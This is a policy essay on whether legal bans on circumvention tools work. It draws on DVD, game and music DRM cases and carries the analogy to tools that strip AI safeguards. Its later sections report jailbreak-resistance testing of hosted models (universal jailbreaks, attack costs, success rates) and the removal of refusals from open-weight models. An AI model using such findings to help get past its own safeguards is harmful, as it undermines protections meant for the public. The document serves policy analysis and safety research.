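DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, reached a public mailing list in October 1999. The film studios sued Eric Corley for posting it on his magazine's website, and a preliminary order made him take it down. He then posted links to other sites that carried it. According to Judge Kaplan's opinion, the list had grown to nearly 500 by July 2000. In November 2001, the appeals court held that Congress could ban code because of what it does. Corley remained under a permanent order, but it did not bind the people running the other sites.

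A California case suggests that the spread of DeCSS became irreversible within months. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the encryption on DVDs, sued Andrew Bunner and others who had posted DeCSS, claiming that they were disclosing a trade secret. In January 2000, about three months after DeCSS appeared, a trial judge ordered them to stop. An appeals court reversed that order four years later because there was too little evidence that the encryption was still a secret when the judge issued the order.

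Better programs soon made DeCSS obsolete. VideoLAN, the project behind the free VLC media player, publishes a library called libdvdcss that also decrypts DVDs. It released a new version in July 2026, almost 25 years after Corley lost his appeal. Some popular versions of Linux, such as Fedora and Ubuntu, leave the library out of their standard installation. Users have to add it themselves, which takes a few minutes, and presumably some never do.

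321 Studios sold DVD X Copy in ordinary shops as well as online, reaching customers who would never have looked at a hackers' mailing list. In April 2002, expecting a lawsuit, it asked a California court to declare its software lawful, and it kept selling for 22 months while the case was pending. Judge Susan Illston ruled against it in February 2004 and barred it from selling any software for circumventing DVD protection. Judge Owen issued a similar order in New York within two weeks. The company closed in August 2004.

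After that, shoppers could no longer buy DVD X Copy along with a new computer, but anyone willing to download a program could already get a substitute. DVD Decrypter was free, and AnyDVD, a paid program from a foreign company, had been on sale online since July 2003. AnyDVD's developers were still releasing new versions in July 2024, although its website has since closed.

The programmer behind DVD Decrypter, known as Lightning UK!, released its last version in March 2005. After receiving a demand letter from Macrovision, he stopped work in June and transferred his rights in the program to the company. In October he released ImgBurn, which kept the disc-writing functions and left out the decryption. This is roughly what a tool ban should achieve when a program's lawful functions can be separated from the banned ones. However, people who wanted to copy films could switch to AnyDVD the same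 day, while lawful users waited about four months for a replacement.

Owning the rights also let Macrovision demand that other websites remove their copies. Unofficial sites kept offering the last version, but nobody updated it after March 2005, so it could not keep up with the new kinds of protection studios put on later discs. Pressure on the author therefore had some effect even though copies survived. The effect would have been much larger if he had been the only person able to write such a program.

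### Twenty-four days without youtube-dl

In October 2020, the RIAA, the record companies' association, sent GitHub a takedown notice for youtube-dl, a free program for saving YouTube videos. According to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*, the RIAA argued that the program bypassed YouTube's protection and that its documentation invited people to pirate popular songs. GitHub took the code down on 23 October. According to ZDNet's *GitHub reinstates youtube-dl library after EFF intervention*, users kept uploading the code again, so GitHub warned them they could lose their accounts, and the code also turned up attached to GitHub's public copy of the RIAA's notice.

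GitHub restored youtube-dl on 16 November. The EFF, representing the developers, had explained that YouTube's own pages contain the code that calculates the "signature" needed to start a video, and that youtube-dl runs that code as any browser would. The developers removed the references to particular songs. GitHub also promised $1 million for a fund to help programmers contest unjustified claims under section 1201.

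Development of youtube-dl continued, and everyone who already had a copy kept it. The project is still on GitHub, though similar complaints later brought down its separate website, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Many users have since moved to yt-dlp, an offshoot that Suno used for its downloads.

No court had ruled youtube-dl a banned tool, so its return doesn't show people defying the law. It shows how much a tool's availability can depend on a middleman. GitHub could make the code harder to find within hours, without a judge, and could reverse that just as easily after reading the other side's letter. YouTube also changes its cipher from time to time, so an old copy of the program eventually fails. A takedown that stopped the maintainers from updating the program would therefore have been more effective against youtube-dl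 than against DeCSS, because the encryption on a DVD never changes after the disc is made.

### Console chips and a salesman's sentence

Team Xecuter sold chips, cartridges and software that let people play pirated games on consoles. It required payment for its main Nintendo Switch product, unlike the hobbyists who share such code for free. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Max Louarn of France, Yuanning Chen of China and Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrests of Louarn and Bowser in *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group "Team Xecuter" in Custody*.

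Only Bowser had been sentenced by early 2022. He pleaded guilty to trafficking in circumvention devices and to a related conspiracy, and a Seattle judge gave him 40 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle its civil suit. Bowser said the group had paid him $1,000 a month to market the devices and get them to retailers, TechSpot reported.

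Prosecutors put Nintendo's losses at $65 million. They asked for five years in prison, partly to deter anyone who might continue the group's work, according to TorrentFreak (2022). Bowser's lawyers answered that he was not the mastermind and that others had profited more. Neither Louarn nor Chen was in custody when the judge sentenced Bowser.

The arrests seem to have ended Team Xecuter's business, but copies of its chips were on sale under other names within about a year. By 2024 buyers could also get a new product called Mig Switch (since renamed Mig Flash), a cartridge that plays game files from a memory card and cannot check whether the owner obtained them lawfully. Nintendo has sued several people for selling it. A determined buyer could therefore still get a device, though probably from a less familiar seller and with more risk of losing the money.

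### Yuzu and its copies

Yuzu was a free emulator, with public source code, that let computers run games written for the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo sued the company behind it, Tropic Haze, on 26 February 2024, claiming that people had downloaded pirated copies of a new Zelda game more than a million times, costing over $60 million in sales.

Tropic Haze settled within a week. It agreed to pay $2.4 million, hand over its web address and stop distributing Yuzu and Citra, its emulator for an older Nintendo console. The next day, the developer of another emulator, Drastic, made its paid app free, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. So the settlement had some effect on people Nintendo hadn't sued, although making an emulator free does not reduce the supply.

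Yuzu's licence allowed anyone to copy and continue the code. When TechPowerUp reported the settlement, it noted that two successors, Nuzu and Suyu, were already online. Archived copies of the original were also circulating, but PC Gamer expected the $2.4 million payment to discourage further development. Ryujinx, an established rival, ran more than 3,000 games by 2024 and remained available until 1 October that year, when its developers shut the project down at Nintendo's request. Other volunteers have kept working on copies of its code.

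Nintendo stopped two experienced teams from developing emulators in seven months. This affected existing users little at first, because the teams' successors inherited finished programs that already ran most games. It might hurt users more when a new console needs a new emulator, because the people who knew how to write one have promised not to.

### Counting takedowns and prosecutions

GitHub publishes a yearly count of takedown notices alleging circumvention. It covers one website, but a very large one.

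| Year | Notices alleging circumvention |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 63 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2022 | 365 |
| 2023 | 406 |
| 2024 | About 457, calculated from the 41% rise the next year |
| 2025 | 645 |

GitHub's count of notices alleging circumvention rose tenfold in five years, but much of the rise came from a change to a web form. On 29 September 2021, GitHub began asking people who submitted a notice whether it concerned circumvention. The average immediately rose from about 2 a month to about 30. GitHub's *Exploring an increase in circumvention claims in our transparency data* (2024) separated the notices the company acted on because of circumvention from those it acted on for other reasons, such as ordinary copyright infringement, and found no acceleration in the first group through 2023. Someone who saw only the totals could easily have concluded that banned tools, or enforcement against them,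 were increasing rapidly.

The 2025 figure is harder to interpret. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes the record to "a few very large takedowns". That explains the number of projects removed better than the number of notices, since one notice can cover thousands of copies. Counting takedown notices of every kind, GitHub removed 47,228 projects in 2025, nearly half of them in August and November.

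Yuzu probably accounts for a similar, earlier jump in removals. GitHub removed 6,358 projects in the second half of 2023 and 18,472 in the first half of 2024, and GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of the increase to a single takedown. In spring 2024, Nintendo sent a notice against more than 8,500 copies of Yuzu's code. If that was the takedown, the increase reflects how widely the program had spread at least as much as how well Nintendo suppressed it.

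Developers seldom contest takedown notices. GitHub processed more than 2,000 notices of all kinds in 2024, and only 41 were contested or withdrawn, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Most of the notices may have been justified. Volunteers may also prefer deleting a project to risking a lawsuit, which is the problem GitHub's defence fund was meant to address.

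Criminal cases are harder to count because there doesn't seem to be a public yearly total for section 1204 alone. The largest operation on record may be from 2007, when federal agents raided 30 homes and businesses in 16 states over chips that let consoles run copied games. The raids alone don't show how many people were convicted, and Team Xecuter was selling chips for newer consoles a decade later. Judging from the visible cases, prosecutors have mostly used section 1204 against people who made money from hardware, which fits its requirement of commercial advantage or private gain.

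### What a working lock is worth

The value of retail removal or delay depends on how much the copyright owner earns from it. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated this for Denuvo, a copy-protection system for computer games. According to heise online's *Games*, he studied 86 games released with Denuvo on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

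Pirates cracked the protection on some of these games within days and on others after months. They might have cracked the most popular games first, which could skew a simple comparison of sales, so Volckmann checked whether price, genre, popularity or user ratings predicted an early crack. He found that they didn't. If the timing is close to random, games that lost their protection early are otherwise much like games that kept it, and he could attribute the difference in revenue to the crack.

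A game that pirates crack in its release week loses about 20% of its total revenue. App2Top reports estimated losses of 5% for a crack at six weeks and almost nothing at twelve. Press accounts differ on the overall average. TechSpot reported that Denuvo protected about 15% of mean total revenue, while heise online reported an average revenue drop of 15% over the first twelve weeks after release, with a median of 20%.

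Volckmann concluded that publishers have "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*). Players dislike Denuvo and blame it for slowing games down. Large publishers such as Ubisoft and Electronic Arts already tend to remove it some months after release.

These estimates support the view that a temporary lock can save a publisher money, but only if it lasts for weeks. *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a period when pirates regularly beat Denuvo within a day, and a lock that fails that fast saves a publisher almost nothing. Schneier expected a new version to restore some of the delay. The benefit came from engineers who kept changing the lock, more than from the law.

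The result was different for music. EMI dropped copy protection from its music downloads in 2007, and the other three major record companies had dropped it completely by 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang 2014) used that gap as a natural experiment, comparing monthly sales of EMI albums with sales of similar albums from the other labels, before and after EMI's change. The sample had 5,864 albums by 634 artists.

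Dropping protection raised digital sales by 10% on average. Albums that had sold poorly gained 30% in this working paper and 40% in the published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, while top sellers gained nothing. Zhang attributes this to buyers sharing unprotected files, which led their friends to discover unfamiliar artists. She tested this on musicians who had recorded for more than one label, such as Al Green. When EMI removed the protection from its albums, the same artists' slower-selling albums at other labels also sold better. Those files were still locked, so a preference for unlocked files could not explain the increase.

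The 10% figure is less certain than the difference between hits and obscure albums. As Zhang recognises, something else about EMI in 2007 could have raised its sales generally, but that would be less likely to help only its lowest-selling albums. The protection on downloads was also weak because record companies sold the same music on CDs, most of which had no copy protection. Pirates could copy the CDs instead of unlocking a download, so the lock stopped few of them while annoying paying customers.

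*Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (Vernik, Purohit and Desai, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that removing restrictions can reduce piracy if enough buyers dislike them. In the model, restrictions make piracy more troublesome but also make the legal product worse. Zhang's data suggest that removing restrictions increased sales, though she did not find that the gains came from changes in piracy.

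AI developers face a similar trade-off. A filter that blocks too many harmless questions gives ordinary users a reason to look for a way around it, and a ban on tools would then have to stop those users as well as people who intend harm.

### Is friction enough?

Copyright owners can make a good case for a ban without claiming that any tool disappeared. Most customers will not install an unfamiliar program from an unfamiliar site to save a few dollars, so a shop that sells only lawful products keeps most of its buyers. Publishers who remove Denuvo after a few months act on this reasoning, since they are content to protect the weeks when a game earns most of its money. Judge Kaplan took a related view of DeCSS. He admitted being troubled by the argument that an order would come too late, but he thought refusing one would reward people for spreading a banned program as fast as they could.

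Critics reply that one surviving copy is enough for a banned tool to keep spreading. Kaplan himself compared the spread of DeCSS to an epidemic that passes from person to person, where closing off the original source doesn't stop the outbreak. Microsoft faced the same problem after it seized Storm-2139's website. Most people who want a pirated film don't even need a circumvention tool, because one person can unlock the film and share it as an ordinary video file for everyone else to download.

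| Tool | What enforcement removed | Wait for an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| DeCSS | The copy on Corley's website | None |
| DVD X Copy | A boxed product in shops | None for people willing to download |
| DVD Decrypter | The official site and all further updates | None, because rivals existed |
| youtube-dl | The main code page, for 24 days | None, because copies stayed online |
| Team Xecuter's chips | The main commercial supplier | Up to about a year |
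| Yuzu | The developers and the official site | None, because Ryujinx and copies of Yuzu were available |

Replacements took longest to appear after the case about hardware. Someone has to manufacture a chip, ship it and collect payment, and the police can interfere at each stage. Tools for removing AI safeguards are software or plain text, so they are more like DeCSS and Yuzu than like chips.

The industry is right about the average customer, and the critics are right about the person who keeps looking. If an app were removed from the main app stores and search results, many teenagers who would have used it to create a sexual image of a classmate would not make the effort to find it elsewhere. But someone planning to make a biological weapon has to solve much harder problems than finding a program that is no longer on GitHub.

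As with an unlocked film, once one person has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, others can download the altered version without using the tool that produced it. A ban on tools would not cover this sharing unless it also covered the altered models. Hosted models are different, because a provider can change its filters after a jailbreak becomes public, much as Denuvo's makers released new versions. The old jailbreak may then stop working, so a ban that slows the development of new ones could have some lasting value.

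### Delay against a lasting danger

A twelve-week delay protects almost all of a game's revenue because demand is concentrated in the weeks after release. The harm from a model without its refusals may not decline that way. If the model would cause harm at a steady rate for ten years, keeping it out of circulation for the first twelve weeks would prevent about 2% of the total.

The assumption that misuse occurs at a steady rate is crude. Misuse could be heaviest just after a model appears, when criminals are trying what it can do and their targets haven't adapted, and delay would then be worth more than 2%. Delay can also help defenders. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a few months might let companies fix the most serious ones before attackers have the same help. Companies have to do the repairs to get this benefit, whereas a game publisher benefits from delay just by continuing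 to sell.

An old model that could help with a dangerous task can still help with it after a better model comes out, unlike an old game, which loses sales as players move on. People who saved the old model don't need the latest one if theirs is good enough. A single successful attempt could also do so much harm that reducing the number of attempts would not make the remaining risk acceptable.

### The missing comparison

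Nobody has observed the same market with and without the ban. Congress applied the tool ban to the whole country on one day in 1998, before most of the products discussed here existed, so no American state or industry was left out for comparison.

The revenue studies do not fill this gap. Volckmann compared games whose lock held with games whose lock was cracked, and Zhang compared albums with and without a lock. Section 1201 was in force in both cases. It forbade cracking Denuvo, and it still protected EMI's locks when EMI abandoned them. The studies therefore estimate a lock's value in a country with a tool ban. Its value in a country without one could be the same or very different.

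The individual cases probably understate deterrence, since a product that a company's lawyers rejected in 2003 never reached the market and nobody wrote about it. Without the ban, large electronics firms might well have sold cheap DVD copiers, as RealNetworks tried to do with RealDVD in 2008. But the cases can also overstate the ban's effect. People now copy fewer DVDs partly because they stream films instead, and they would have switched to streaming without section 1201.

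A better test would compare countries that adopted similar bans at different times, using figures on how many people obtained circumvention tools and what they paid. Court records and GitHub's notices can't supply those figures because they record enforcement but not what users could still get.

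## What researchers report about working under the ban

A tool ban can also stop people who have lawful reasons to make or share a tool. Court records show little about them, because nobody files a lawsuit or a takedown notice when a scientist drops a project because a university lawyer is nervous. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' own accounts, starting with two episodes in 2001, less than three years after the tool bans took effect.

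### A paper about music watermarks

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and technology companies, planned to control digital music with watermarks, inaudible signals in the recording that players would detect and obey. In September 2000 it invited the public to try to defeat them. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues succeeded, and an academic workshop accepted their paper.

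About two weeks before the workshop, Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA executive and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, sent Felten a letter. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) acknowledged that the team appeared to want to do scientific research. But one of the watermarks was already in use on DVD-Audio discs, and he warned that publication "would subject your research team to enforcement actions under the DMCA". He urged the team to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed.

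Oppenheim sent copies to Princeton's general counsel, the head of Felten's department, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked. In a declaration published by EFF (2001), a member of the programme committee recalled an email from the chair about the organisers' own possible liability. The authors withdrew the paper on 26 April, the day they were due to present it. Communications of the ACM attributes their decision to threats against the authors, the committee members and all their employers. Conference organisers and universities have less to gain from a disputed paper than its authors do, so threatening them can work even if the authors are willing to take the risk.

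The EFF then sued the RIAA, SDMI, the watermark company Verance and the Justice Department on the researchers' behalf in New Jersey, as Linux Today reported. The RIAA backed down, and the team presented its paper in August, less than four months late. A judge dismissed the suit in November because he saw no remaining dispute. As a result, no court decided whether a scientific paper can be a banned "technology".

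SDMI's contest rules had allowed participants to attack the sample files, so Oppenheim had little basis for objecting to the circumvention itself. He objected to the team telling other people how to do it, which is closer to what the tool ban covers. A similar threat against a paper would be less credible today, given the government's concession about Green's book, but that concession did not extend to code.

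### An arrest in Las Vegas

On 16 July 2001 FBI agents in Las Vegas arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had just given a talk at a hackers' conference about the weak protection of e-books. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the restrictions from e-books in Adobe's format, so that buyers could copy them, print them or have a computer read them aloud.

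Adobe had complained to the FBI, but within a week of the arrest, after protests, it called for Sklyarov's release. Prosecutors continued the case anyway. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody and had to stay in the United States until December 2001, when prosecutors let him go home in return for his testimony. A jury in San Jose acquitted ElcomSoft on 17 December 2002. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, and the foreman told reporters that the jurors considered the program illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law.

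Prosecutors charged Sklyarov over a commercial product, although campaigners often describe him as a researcher jailed for a conference talk. His case is therefore better evidence of the risk to people who sell tools than of the risk to scholars. Some scholars still took it as a warning. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, announced in August 2001 that he had found a serious flaw in HDCP, the encryption on digital video cables, but would not publish it because he feared liability when he visited the United States. The debate usually lacks examples like this, in which a named person withheld a specific result and cited section 1201 as the reason. The public lost little in this instance, because another team published an attack on the same system that November.

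### Permission to test and permission to share

Two of the Act's permanent exceptions, sections 1201(g) and 1201(j), are meant for researchers. Section 1201(g) covers people who need to break the encryption on copyrighted works to look for flaws in the encryption. A court deciding whether they qualify must consider whether they published their findings in a way that advanced knowledge or in a way that helped infringers, and whether and when they told the copyright owner what they found. It must also consider whether they study, work or have training in the field, which puts self-taught hobbyists at a disadvantage.

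The exception lets researchers give a circumvention tool to a collaborator or to someone who will verify their results, but it does not mention publishing the tool for everyone.

Section 1201(g), the exception for encryption research, would probably not have helped Felten. It defines encryption as scrambling and unscrambling information, whereas a watermark adds a signal to music but anyone can still hear the music. The exception also covers only tools for defeating access controls, and a watermark that limits copying looks more like a copy control. Congress asked for a report on how the exception affected research, but set a deadline of October 1999, a year before the ban on the act of circumvention took effect. It is therefore unsurprising that the officials found no effect when they reported in 2000.

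Section 1201(j) covers people who access a computer or network, with authorisation, solely to find, investigate or correct a security flaw. They may distribute their tools more widely than encryption researchers may, but a tool must not "otherwise violate" the ban on tools for defeating access controls. That ban applies to tools designed primarily for that purpose, which includes almost any program written to break an access control, so a literal reading would cancel most of this permission. A court would presumably avoid that reading, but no toolmaker can be sure.

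People who test devices without the manufacturer's help mostly rely on a different permission, the security-research exemption that the Librarian adopted in 2015. Felten was among those who petitioned for it. It has grown in stages:

- In 2015 it covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and some medical devices. Most of it took effect only a year later, and a researcher who broke any other law lost its protection.
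- In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of devices and the requirement of a "controlled" test environment.
- In 2021 the Librarian removed the condition about other laws. A researcher who breaks the computer intrusion law can still face liability under that law, but no longer loses the exemption as a result.

Some researchers also wanted to delete the word "solely" from the requirement that they act solely for good-faith research, because they worried that publishing a paper or earning a salary might disqualify them. The U.S. Copyright Office kept the word because it saw no specific evidence that anyone had been deterred. At the Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, recalled that his side stopped asking for the change after the Office explained that neither publication nor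 employment would count against a researcher. Officials can apparently relieve some fears by explaining a rule in writing.

| | Encryption research, 1201(g) | Security testing, 1201(j) | Security-research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permission | Must try to get the copyright owner's | Must have the computer owner's or operator's | None for a lawfully acquired device |
| Building a tool | Allowed for one's own research | Allowed solely for authorised testing | Not covered |
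| Sharing a tool | With collaborators and people who verify the work | Allowed solely for authorised testing | Not covered |

The right-hand column shows the same gap that lets a farmer unlock a tractor but not buy a tool to do it. Section 1201(j) might narrow that gap for security testing. A hospital that owns an infusion pump can arguably authorise a test of it. This would protect a company that sells the hospital a testing program, but only if the program's sole purpose is such testing. Zambrano Ramos (2024), in *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, an article for NTIA, lists uncertainty about third-party help among the agency's main concerns. He warns that fair use could become "a luxury reserved for those with sufficient means".

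This gap probably harms expert researchers least, because they can write their own tools, although the ban on manufacture technically applies to them too. It matters more to journalists, small charities and local governments that want to check a product but employ no programmers. None of the defendants in the leading section 1201 cases made tools for security testing, so the risk to companies that supply such tools may be mostly theoretical, but a cautious company could still decide not to supply them.

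### The letter from AI researchers

In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing of their products. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) set out the reasoning behind the letter. The companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models, and some researchers feared that they would lose their accounts or face legal action. The paper proposed that companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

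According to the paper, fear affects which studies researchers do as well as whether they do any. Some test a model's text rather than its images, because offensive pictures are more likely to provoke a reaction. Others wait for somebody else to go first, or share a sensitive finding with a few close contacts instead of publishing it. These accounts are plausible, but they come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common each problem is.

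Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, gave a more specific example at the Copyright Office's hearing that April. Researchers in his laboratory had thought about evaluating OpenAI's systems. They read the terms of service and emailed the company, which never replied, and they still had "lingering concerns" about liability. He did not say that they had given up. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said that testers hired to examine a company's chatbot may find a flaw in the underlying model, which belongs to another developer, and that some testers were unsure whether they could safely report it.

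The clearest written example came from a paper on automated jailbreaks. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum from supporters of the proposed AI exemption, quotes the paper's explanation that the team ran only "a small experiment" because of usage limits and the risk of suspension. The team did less research as a result and recorded this at the time. But they were worried about losing an account, and the passage does not mention legal liability.

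### The copyright owners' answer

Steven Englund, who represented film, music, video game and news companies at the hearing, had searched the open letter for any mention of circumvention or section 1201 and found none. He argued that the Copyright Office could do nothing about a project that stopped because of a company's terms of service. Longpre answered that the letter was written on behalf of a whole community and so did not name particular statutes, but that it did mention fear of legal reprisal. Englund's argument was stronger, and the Office later refused the exemption on similar grounds.

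The supporters noted in their memorandum that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof when it granted related exemptions in the past. But David Taylor, who spoke for the body that licenses DVD encryption, said researchers had won the security exemption by bringing concrete examples to one proceeding after another, and that the AI researchers had not done so.

Copyright owners had argued in 2015 that the permanent exceptions already covered legitimate security research. The Register disagreed because the conditions in sections 1201(g) and 1201(j) excluded too much of it. In its 2017 study, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress widen the exception for security testing. By 2024 the owners could also cite the exemption. The Justice Department agreed that the exemption covered many kinds of research into the security of AI models, but doubted that it extended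 to research into bias and other harmful output. Englund presumed that it covered only security.

The owners' answer is fairly persuasive for a researcher who wants to break a lock on a device they own, because the exemption is now broad and the Office has renewed it repeatedly. The answer is much less persuasive for someone who wants to supply a tool. NTIA (2024) also reports examples from past proceedings of software vendors using access controls to resist research into flaws in their products, which has little to do with protecting copyright.

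Morgan Reed, who represented app developers, objected that a company cannot tell an unknown tester from an attacker, so it would be negligent not to block both. He suggested that researchers contact companies first, and offered to help them do it. Longpre replied that thousands of researchers could not all negotiate with companies that had one or two people answering such emails.

### Promises not to sue

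Companies have since offered some of the protection the letter requested. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that none of seven AI developers protected outside research comprehensively. Most legal promises covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The comparison covered products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it describes the industry in early 2024 better than the industry today.

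Three developers had gone somewhat further:

- OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on problems with its models, and in limited cases to academic safety research, after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper.
- Anthropic began paying for new jailbreaks that work across many requests in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.
- Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its service if researchers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise.

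HackerOne (2026) announced a standard framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and assigns their work. Anthropic's policy asks people who find a vulnerability to do only what is needed to prove it exists, and to coordinate with the company on when to publish.

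A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it. In Cohen's example, the company that hired the testers could promise not to sue them, but it could not make that promise for the developer of the underlying model. This limit would matter more if the government enforced a ban on tools that remove AI safeguards, because a developer's promise would not bind prosecutors.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the computer intrusion law, but it can withdraw that policy. A Lawfare article based on interviews with researchers describes uncertainty about whether recent improvements will last, because many depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance.

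### How much work did the law prevent?

Nobody has counted abandoned studies, and the existing surveys cover legal threats in general. In a 2016 survey of 414 security researchers by an NTIA-convened working group, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. That figure reflects attitudes rather than behavior, and 92% said they generally did coordinate disclosure. In a 2026 survey of security researchers and journalists, most respondents had not retracted or changed their work despite receiving threats. Neither survey covers people who avoided the field altogether.

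For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain, who discussed 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. All 36 researchers had dealt with legal risk, so the interviews can show how a threat affects a project but not what share of researchers face one. Much of the concern was about the two countries' computer intrusion laws, which would remain even if Congress repealed section 1201.

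Lawsuits against good-faith researchers are rare. In the two best-known section 1201 cases involving academics, Felten's and Green's, the researchers were the plaintiffs. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues acknowledge in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017) that the familiar examples of legal action against researchers are anecdotal. Lawsuits may be rare because companies seldom object to such work, or because a letter is usually enough to stop it, as it was at first with Felten.

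Researchers have also published a great deal about AI models. Longpre and his colleagues cite dozens of papers on jailbreaks and other attacks, so fear does not seem to have stopped the work. This record fits better with their narrower claim that fear has shifted research towards safer topics and more accessible models.

No one has proven that section 1201 harms AI research, but that is weak evidence that a new ban would be harmless. The Copyright Office thinks the present law probably does not cover jailbreaks, so researchers have little to fear from it. A ban written for AI safeguards would cover them. Researchers who attack a model often publish their code so that others can check the result, and that code may have no other use. If Congress copied section 1201(g), researchers could send the code to a collaborator or a reviewer but could not safely post it online.

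## Tests of how well AI safeguards withstand removal

A ban on removal tools can reduce misuse only if people need the tools. Recent tests suggest that an attacker needs skill, patience or a good tool to get dangerous help from the best-protected hosted models, but needs little skill, patience or tooling to get it from an open-weight model.

### The effort needed to break a hosted model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its staff look for a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one for every system they tested, but some systems took far more work than others. An expert broke one leading model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Another leading model, released six months later, took more than seven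 hours and a new attack, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Both attacks were attempts to get help with biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. AISI often found models much easier to break on other subjects, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes most of the rest to how much work each developer put into its defences.

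*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of an attack in dollars. The researchers used a program that generates attacks automatically to run several hundred thousand prompts against four hosted models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks.

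| Hosted model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's program. They exclude the cost of building one, which a tool ban would raise. That cost might not matter much for the weaker models, because some of the successful attacks used material that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found has a known defence, already in use at other companies. The makers of the weaker models could therefore probably gain more from copying their competitors' safeguards than from a ban by Congress.

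The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rates are 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they are 5.7% and 6.2%. An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 25% in ten attempts and about 95% in a hundred. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

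Gray Swan also ran a public competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to AI models. Of those messages, 2.8% broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but the result suggests that jailbreaking takes a skill most people lack. A tool that supplied this skill could help many people who lack it.

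### Repairs after release

A provider can respond to an attack on a hosted model by monitoring requests, closing the attacker's account, changing the safeguards or, if necessary, withdrawing the model. The calculation about a hundred attempts doesn't account for these responses, though a provider might well notice the first twenty attempts.

Providers do change safeguards after release. The biosecurity group SecureBio tests models with 542 harmless, borderline and hazardous biology prompts, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the results of repeating the test on the same models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter. Grok 4.7's rate fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. A ban on removal tools would not stop a provider from loosening its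 own safeguards.

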